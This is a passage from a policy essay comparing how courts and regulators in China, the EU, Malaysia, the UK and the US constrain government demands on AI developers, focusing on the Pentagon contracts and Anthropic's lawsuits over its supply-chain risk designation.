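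The Chinese system is weakest on review of official decisions. A company can sue over an administrative decision, but a court cannot strike down a departmental regulation such as the Interim Measures. A company that wants an internal review of a national department's decision generally has to ask the same department. Judges also work under the Communist Party's leadership, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly told them to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. A developer whose registration stalls can therefore read the rule it supposedly failed to meet, but has little chance of proving to anyone outside the executive that it complied.

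### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into products. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk.

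The European Commission enforces these duties. Under Article 91 it can demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, through the programming interface or the source code, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that the evaluation has shown to be serious, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

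Although the Act calls these measures requests, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. The developer therefore knows in advance what penalty it may face for refusing, which OpenAI did not know in June 2026.

Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding. A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait, and the Commission must give its reasons. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions and cancel or change a fine.

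Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for a measure to reduce risk, but not for withdrawal, the harshest of the three options, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably require more, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. The Commission might also call a case urgent and skip the ten days. An official facing something like the Fable 5 jailbreak could therefore act almost as quickly as Lutnick did. But the official would have to cite a duty in the Act and could not bar only foreigners from using the model, because the Act governs the model's safety regardless of who uses it.

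Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. Cases in the EU's courts often take more than a year, so judges are unlikely to clarify the limits of the withdrawal power soon.

### Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. In July 2025 it produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and a Turkish court blocked access to some of its posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The prosecutor had a published law and a judge's order, a stronger legal basis than Hegseth or Trump had in February 2026, but the law itself punishes political speech.

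Six months later, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. India's ministry sent X a strongly worded letter on 2 January 2026, and an official later cited X's response as a reason to make advisories binding. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of each other. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

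Malaysia and the United Kingdom both acted in the second week of January, under different laws. Malaysia's communications regulator used a 1998 law that makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive content and requires network companies to help prevent offences. It sent notices to X and xAI, found that their response relied mainly on users reporting abuse, and restricted access on 11 January, without needing court approval. It lifted the restriction on 23 January, after X had added safeguards.

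The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content. Ofcom must give a company its provisional findings and consider the reply before deciding. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it needs a court order to have a service blocked.

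| | Malaysia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A general offence of sending obscene or offensive content | Specific duties for online platforms |
| Who can block | The regulator, through network companies | A court, at the regulator's request |
| Hearing before a block | Notices and written replies | Provisional findings, a reply and then a court hearing |
| Main risk | A broad offence that could reach lawful speech | Harm continues while the case proceeds |

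Malaysia's method was better for the women in the pictures in January, and the restriction lasted only twelve days. But the same broad offence would also support blocking a chatbot that embarrasses a minister. The British act is more precise, which makes it harder to misuse but also leaves gaps. It mainly covers services where users see one another's content, so a chatbot that only answers one person at a time can fall outside it.

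### Why a published rule is not enough

Scored on the six questions, the cases differ most on procedure and review.

| Case | Legal source | Published standard | Stated reasons | Fair procedure | Independent review | Refusal without unrelated punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, after the order | Yes | Yes |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely, one exchange in two days | Yes | Yes |
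| India, first advisory, 2024 | Doubtful | No | Partly | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| China, registration | Yes | Partly, with vague political terms | Uncertain | Partly | Very little | Uncertain |
| EU, withdrawal power | Yes | Partly, with a loose test for withdrawal | Required | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Yes | Partly, with a broad offence | Yes | Partly | After the block | Yes |
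| United Kingdom, Grok, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Required | Yes | Yes, before any block | Yes |

Published rules may matter less than this scoring implies. Criticism led India to drop its permission requirement in two weeks, faster than any court acted in these cases. Ireland's data protection authority has also achieved a lot by asking. In June 2024, after talks with the authority, Meta agreed to stop plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and according to Christakis, Meta resumed with better notices and an easier way to object.

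Ireland's data protection authority based its requests on the GDPR. Meta could look up what the authority might do if it refused, and the authority had to be ready to prove its case. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' posts. X agreed to end the practice permanently, and the case closed the next month. Platforms in India had no such text to consult in March 2024. They could only complain and hope for a change, which works best for large companies with press contacts.

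A published rule is necessary because without one, companies and judges have nothing to hold officials to. The Indian notice failed because an officer's rank was too low, and the Italian fine failed because the case belonged in Dublin. Neither defect would have mattered if officials had been free to make up the procedure.

China and Turkey show that a published rule is not a sufficient limit on government demands. Both governments acted under published law, and Turkey's went through a court. But a law that makes it an offence to insult the president, or lets officials decide what subverts the state, gives officials most of the freedom they would have under an unpublished rule, and judges who answer to the government will not restrict that freedom.

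Even in Italy, where the courts are independent, OpenAI needed sixteen months to overturn a fine, and DeepSeek lost access to the market in two days. A company that must restore its service within a week will accept the regulator's terms even if a judge would eventually have rejected them. The speed of review therefore matters almost as much as the rule. The British act requires a court to approve a block before it takes effect, although the service can keep harming people in the meantime. Where officials must act first, requiring a court to confirm the order within a short deadline would protect the company better than an appeal that takes years.

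## How companies have responded

A company usually has to respond to a government demand long before a judge can rule on it, so its response determines what happens in the first weeks or months. American developers responded to the demands of 2026 in several ways, and the largest developers used more than one.

Google and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. OpenAI accepted them too, but negotiated extra wording on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic refused, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and sued when the government punished it. No other major developer is known to have gone to court. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both complied with government demands while objecting in public. Anthropic disabled two models under the export order, and OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6.

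Companies' quiet cooperation with the government leaves less evidence, but a lawsuit made some of that evidence public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all promised to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff.

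Companies can also refuse quietly. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Two months later it signed a classified contract.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. It published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models on its classified networks "for all lawful purposes". It may not let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

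These limits mostly repeat existing rules. The clause requires a human decision only if the department's policy does. Fortune (2026) reported that some legal experts saw a gap over large-scale analysis of Americans' data, the same gap that had worried Amodei. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

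On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording for its agreement with the Pentagon. The wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it buys commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it. In September OpenAI said that its signed agreement reflects the company's limits.

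The addition matters because it restricts something the law may allow, but "intentionally" may not cover Americans' data that turns up in a search for something else. OpenAI also says its contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contracts do not usually work that way. The published extract gives a date for the weapons directive, which supports OpenAI's claim for that directive, but it contains no general statement that later changes do not count.

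OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models in the cloud, operates its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff helping the government. It says this lets it check that nobody crosses its limits, which Anthropic could not do with the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a connected drone could take its targets from a model in a data centre. Amodei dismissed the contract as "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

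The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and later said it was not final. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Even if the document was only a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted a supplier to change its model's behaviour as well as what its contract allowed.

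### Google and the other suppliers

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Google has confirmed that the contract exists but has not published its details, and the technology news site The Information reported its terms from an anonymous source, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relays a report that Google and the Pentagon agreed the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But under the reported terms, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against domestic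 surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and soon added Oracle. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) quotes the department as saying the agreements cover "lawful operational use". One of the contracts requires human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to an unnamed person cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), who did not say which company had obtained this term. Microsoft and Amazon had worked on classified systems for years, and it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them.

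| Company | Permitted use | Known limits | Kind of limit | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Intentional surveillance of Americans; directing weapons where rules require human control | Contractual, plus cloud hosting and OpenAI's own filters | Extracts that OpenAI published; a heavily redacted contract |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Contractual wording that critics call unenforceable; filters that Google must adjust on request | That the contract exists; press reports of its terms |
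| xAI | All lawful use | None known | Unknown | Press reports; redacted 2025 paperwork |
| Microsoft and Amazon | "Lawful operational use" | None known | Unknown | The Pentagon's announcement |

Only OpenAI is known to have changed its terms after criticism. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

### Employees, industry and former officials

On 9 March, dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in a filing to Judge Lin. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), they wrote that today's AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon ten days before the filing, and Google signed seven weeks after it.

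Hours before Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon became public, more than 560 employees asked the company's chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. About a thousand had signed by early May. A 2018 letter with three times as many signatures helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google has since shut internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining power.

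Four trade associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Members had spent weeks trying to work out what the social media posts required of them. A brief like this lets companies object without signing their own names, which helps those that want to keep their contracts.

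In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full court to rehear the case, Foretek (2026) reports. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the dispute a risk to free speech. The America First Policy Institute was the Pentagon's main outside supporter in court. OpenAI took the contract Anthropic had refused but told the government that it opposed the supply-chain risk designation.

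### What refusal cost and gained

Anthropic said in its March complaint that the government's measures could jeopardise "hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term". It estimated in evidence to Lin that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both figures were forecasts, and Lin suspended most of the measures within a month.

More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and a partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic now says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has assessed that figure. In the prospectus it gave investors before its shares went on sale, Anthropic said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", and put contracts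 with government agencies at less than 1% of annual revenue (Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). The direct loss of government sales was therefore small, and the larger danger was that defence contractors and nervous businesses would leave too. Anthropic tried to limit this by telling customers that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

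The Pentagon also replaced Claude. Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, and that he expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael, who had an obvious interest in praising the replacements, as saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

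The gains are harder to measure. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the break, according to the journalist Barbara Booth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion when the dispute began, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, and the new share price put it well above $1 trillion. The company survived its refusal, but this doesn't show that refusing helped it grow. Businesses were already buying its coding tools in large numbers, and free consumer downloads bring in little money.

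The dispute also continues for investors. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television, the morning after the first day of trading, that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two at issue in Lin's ruling, which found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others.

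Anthropic also kept working for the government while suing it. According to Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic spent substantial resources using its Mythos model to secure important software, at no charge to national security customers. In April, the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use the model. Michael explained the apparent contradiction in May by calling Mythos a "separate national security moment". The Pentagon also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

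### Why most companies sign

OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). They signed anyway, partly because of the incentives developers face. If two developers that want a firm limit both refuse to sell without it, the Pentagon has to bargain. If only one refuses, the other takes the contract, and the first loses money without securing the limit. Each developer therefore does better by signing, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither signed.

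A company can soften this by signing first and improving the terms afterwards, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon had agreed, no supplier would have lost business by insisting on them. Google's contract, reached two months later on apparently weaker terms, suggests that the Pentagon did not treat OpenAI's terms as a minimum.

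After the designation, a company that refused risked losing more than one sale. Google could argue that rejecting the clause carried what Fortune called "significant legal and business risks". A lawsuit adds to those risks because the same administration decides on export licences, early access to new models and other contracts. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that measures like the June export order could happen again, although there is little evidence that the order was a response to its lawsuits. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more government business to protect than Anthropic had. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, so they had money in the company while selling to the customer it had refused.

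Developers that jointly refuse government demands risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a worthy motive is a weak defence. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers checking whether treatments were necessary. The dentists had argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases for poor defendants until the city raised their pay.

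The developers' best precedent is a 1982 decision protecting a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. The Court reasoned that the boycotters wanted equal rights, not a commercial advantage. AI companies could make the same argument for a limit on surveillance, which would not raise their prices. But the boycotters were customers, while the developers compete with one another for the Pentagon's money, as the dentists competed for patients. I think a joint refusal would carry serious legal risk, especially since the Justice Department both enforces the Sherman Act and defends the Pentagon in court.

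Companies face less antitrust risk if each makes its own decision and announces it publicly, or if they lobby Congress together. The Defense Production Act protects some cooperation between competitors from antitrust claims, but only under government-sponsored agreements, so it does not help companies that are resisting the government.

### Does refusal protect the public?

Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that Hegseth compared Anthropic's terms to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at" at a Senate hearing on 30 April. Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by phone was uncomfortably similar, but the company could not have stopped a mission on the Pentagon's own systems.

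OpenAI appears to have more of that power. By its own account, it runs filters on the Pentagon's classified work and keeps "full discretion" over them, so it could block a lawful request as an officer makes it. The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 seems to cover such filters too. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it announced that it was excluding Anthropic for seeking a veto. One explanation is that OpenAI had accepted that the government may use the model for anything lawful, so the Pentagon expected the filters to block only what the contract forbids. Another is that OpenAI's control is weaker than it sounds. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract released to The Intercept.

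Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to companies having this kind of influence at all. She told The Intercept that private corporations are gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Her objection applies to suppliers that sign as well as those that refuse, because the signers design the filters, advise on strategy and, in OpenAI's case, may send engineers to combat commands.

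A refusal gives a company more power when the government has fewer other suppliers. Michael admitted in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. During that period, Anthropic's limits could have obstructed a policy that elected officials had chosen, at least until a replacement was ready. By May the Pentagon had eight suppliers, and Anthropic's refusal could no longer obstruct the policy.

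Anthropic's refusal protected the public only a little. It started an argument that led OpenAI to add its surveillance clause within days, but the effect did not last, since Google's terms in April were looser. A company also cannot easily enforce a contractual limit when it cannot see how the customer uses its product. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

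I think the decision remained a public one after Anthropic refused, because the Pentagon kept the power to decide and quickly found companies willing to carry its decision out. A company's limits are an unreliable safeguard because it can drop them for commercial reasons, as Google did in 2025 when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the March wording fixed the gap in his company's contract, but TechRadar reports that he did not want people's safety to depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

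## What courts and Congress can change

Courts and Congress can set limits so that the public does not have to trust AI companies or spy agencies. In 2026, two federal courts set most of those limits. They freed Anthropic's ordinary customers from Hegseth's ban but left the Pentagon almost as free as before to drop Claude. Congress could do more, but by early December none of the main AI bills had become law.

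### The March injunction

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Judge Lin barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive against Claude and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. The agencies could not keep earlier instructions in force, and had to report by 6 April on how they were complying. A company that wins such an order normally puts up money in case the order later proves wrong, and Lin set the amount at $100.

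Lin's order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February before the posts, so officials could still do anything that had been lawful then. They did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier. In the accompanying opinion, which *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces, she declined to say who should decide what military AI is safe enough to do. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*).

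AP (2026) reported that Michael said the order would disrupt Hegseth's "full ability to conduct military operations with the partners it chooses". The order's own terms show that this is wrong about whom the Pentagon buys from. The objection is stronger for contractors, because Hegseth could no longer use Section 3252 to keep Claude out of the systems that other companies built for the Pentagon.

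Lin delayed the order for a week so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, to suspend it. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency suspension. It may not have needed one, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force.

### The refusal in Washington

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation too. The test for such a request is much the same as for a preliminary injunction, and includes the harm to the other side and the public interest. On 8 April the judges refused without predicting who would win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won.

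But the judges counted that harm as mostly financial. According to the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had stopped it from speaking. The judges also treated Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected as evidence that the designation did not hurt much, though he had every reason to reassure customers who might leave. They weighed the harm to Anthropic against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war.

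Lin's order partly answers that last point, since she had lifted a designation without requiring anyone to buy anything. But the D.C. Circuit was also considering Claude inside contractors' products, where the Pentagon doesn't choose the model. Without a designation, the department would have had to negotiate Claude's removal contract by contract, which is slower, though Anthropic had offered to help.

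The two courts also measured harm differently. In her later ruling, Lin treated the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable in itself, and she counted the fear the measures had caused among other companies and researchers. A rich company that keeps speaking out can therefore still suffer irreparable harm under her approach. The D.C. Circuit's approach mostly requires the company to show lost money, which then counts for little when weighed against a war.

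The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite the case, but further briefing and a second petition stretched it to 200 days from filing to decision. The judges held a hearing on 19 May and asked for more briefs two days later. On 4 June Anthropic told them that it had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration. By mid-June there was a second petition, which the court joined to the first, ordering another round of briefs that ended on 3 August. The ruling came on 25 September, more than three weeks after the end of the 180 days the Pentagon had set for removing Anthropic's products, so a win for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude in most of the systems concerned.

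### The August judgment and what followed

When Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the government asked her to send the Section 3252 designation back to the Pentagon for correction but leave it in force meanwhile. The D.C. Circuit had done this nine days earlier in the case of the Chinese lidar maker Hesai. Lin refused because Hesai had won only on procedure, whereas Hegseth had gone beyond what the statute allowed. She added that the government had shown no harm from her March injunction, which had been in place for five months.

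The government also argued that cancelling the designation was enough and that Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California should not add a permanent injunction. Lin ruled that cancellation would not stop agencies from following Trump's directive again or protect Anthropic from new retaliation. The government was still defending the measures and would not agree to an order against them.

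*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) describes the separate order in which Lin set out the relief. It cancelled the designation, the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and nine agencies' orders dropping Claude. It also bound the five agencies that had defeated one of Anthropic's claims by showing that their steps were provisional. The agencies must withdraw their earlier instructions. Lin kept the power to enforce compliance and refused to delay the order by even seven days. Paragraph 14 leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or change suppliers by lawful means.

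The President was not a defendant, so the injunction binds his agencies but not him. It also does not cover what the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic never answered the government's argument on that point.

After the judgment, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its industrial base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was correct, because Lin's judgment did not affect the Section 4713 designation. But the post did not mention that the other designation was gone, or that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers.

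That confusion continued after the judgment. Lee and colleagues report that contracting offices had been asking companies to certify that they do not use Claude, with no consistent wording or scope, so a correct answer for one contract may be wrong for another. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors in October to treat the designation as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology as well.

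### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to take the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's judgment and earlier precedent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also disputes the majority's view that any missing procedure was harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision, The Vanguard USA reports. Under that view, a Secretary who has already made up his mind never has to wait for a company's reply.

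The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek reported. It can point out that officials have rarely used Section 4713 and that the full court could wait for a second case. That argument is weaker under this statute because challenges to these decisions can go only to the D.C. Circuit. No other appeals court can disagree with the ruling, and disagreement between appeals courts is the most common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. A mistake that the full court leaves uncorrected would therefore probably stand for years.

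A rehearing requires the votes of a majority of the court's active judges. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But more recently, on 2 December, the court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). Four judges wrote that new government disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date. That reason does not apply to Anthropic, so the refusal is weak evidence about its chances.

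If the court refuses to rehear the case, the Pentagon's designation stands and Anthropic has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear it. The broad reading of "manipulate" would then apply to every technology supplier to the federal government. If the court agrees, it would normally cancel the judgment of 25 September, but the designation would stay in force until the judges suspended or overturned it.

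What Anthropic would gain from winning depends on the ground:

- A ruling that Section 4713 covers only hostile conduct, as Judge Henderson argued, would protect any supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. The court could then leave the constitutional claims undecided.
- A ruling that Hegseth should have given notice first would help least. The Pentagon could give Anthropic notice, read its reply and exclude it again.
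- A ruling that he was punishing speech would be hardest for the Pentagon to get around, since better paperwork does not cure a bad motive. It would also bring the two courts into line.

In the California case, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal against the March preliminary injunction on 27 April and told the government to return within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ends. The pending petition has presumably delayed that deadline. Lee and colleagues think the August judgment has probably superseded the appeal, because it replaced the preliminary injunction with a permanent one. To challenge the permanent injunction, the government needed to file a new appeal by 26 October. On 19 October, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned only the earlier appeal.

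If the government let the deadline pass, Lin's judgment is final and the two designations will keep their opposite outcomes. If it appealed, it has a harder task than Anthropic has in Washington, because Lin's findings on retaliation, due process and the statute would each be enough to support the relief against the Section 3252 designation, and the government would have to defeat all three. But a reversal on the constitutional findings alone would let the civilian agencies carry out Trump's directive again.

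### What lawsuits do not reach

The lawsuits narrowed the government's measures. Hegseth's post had covered everything a military contractor might buy from Anthropic, and the remaining restrictions cover only work for the Pentagon. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to sue, because it had money for two cases at once and because Hegseth and Trump had published both the punishment and their reasons for it.

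An official who kept quiet would be much harder to sue. Section 3252 lets the Secretary withhold the basis for excluding a supplier, and when he does, the supplier cannot challenge that decision through a bid protest, the usual way to contest a contract award. A company could keep losing contracts without knowing why. Commerce's letters on export licences are also normally private, and Congress has barred most judicial review of them.

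Judges never ruled on several of the year's most important demands. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's customer Legion dropped its case over the export order. Courts have therefore said a good deal about excluding a supplier but nothing about most of the government's other methods.

Agencies can also stop buying from a company after losing to it in court. Those that Lin ordered to withdraw their instructions on Claude do not have to use it again, and a company that suspects continued retaliation has little evidence to show a judge. The Supreme Court's 1996 decision protecting contractors from retaliation involved an existing contractor, and the Court expressly left open whether the same protection covers companies bidding for new contracts. Anthropic could therefore find it harder to challenge the next refusal than the first.

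### Three bills on advanced models

Congress can write rules that apply before a dispute begins. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Part of it would have written the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part about the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents.

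Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival proposals have appeared. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
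|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | House bill, led by Trahan | Senate proposal by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Who decides | A Commerce Department regulator | A Commerce Department regulator | A Commerce Department regulator, with government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive power | Blocking a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
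| Closest event of 2026 | The withdrawal of Fable 5 | OpenAI's wait to release GPT-5.6 | Anthropic's promises of early access and joint research |

The FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards for when a regulator may block a "dangerous" model, so a developer might learn the test only when its model fails. Independent audits would help, because the company would at least see the findings. Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press statements, quotes Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI praising the July version for its "strong auditing provisions".

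The MONITOR Act would formalise what OpenAI did voluntarily. At present, a developer may legally release a model if the government doesn't respond. If the law required approval, the developer would have to wait for it, so much would depend on the government's deadline. A drug company that applies to begin tests on people may start after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. A similar rule for AI would let a developer release its model if the government didn't object in time. OpenAI waited 12 days in June, and a licensing law without a deadline could easily keep a company waiting longer.

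The SAFE AI Act would station evaluators inside companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. An evaluator at Anthropic on 12 June could have tested Amazon's jailbreak that afternoon, before Lutnick sent his letter. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which gives them a reason to be careful that does not depend on an official's judgment. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so it would not affect the models of 2027.

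Much of the protection for companies would come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which would bind the new regulator by default. The Act bars arbitrary decisions and requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. Before withdrawing a licence, agencies must normally give written notice and a chance to correct the problem, except where public safety requires faster action. Anthropic had none of these rights in June because Congress had exempted export controls. Congress could extend that exemption to the new regulator with a single sentence.

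### Contract terms and the annual defence bill

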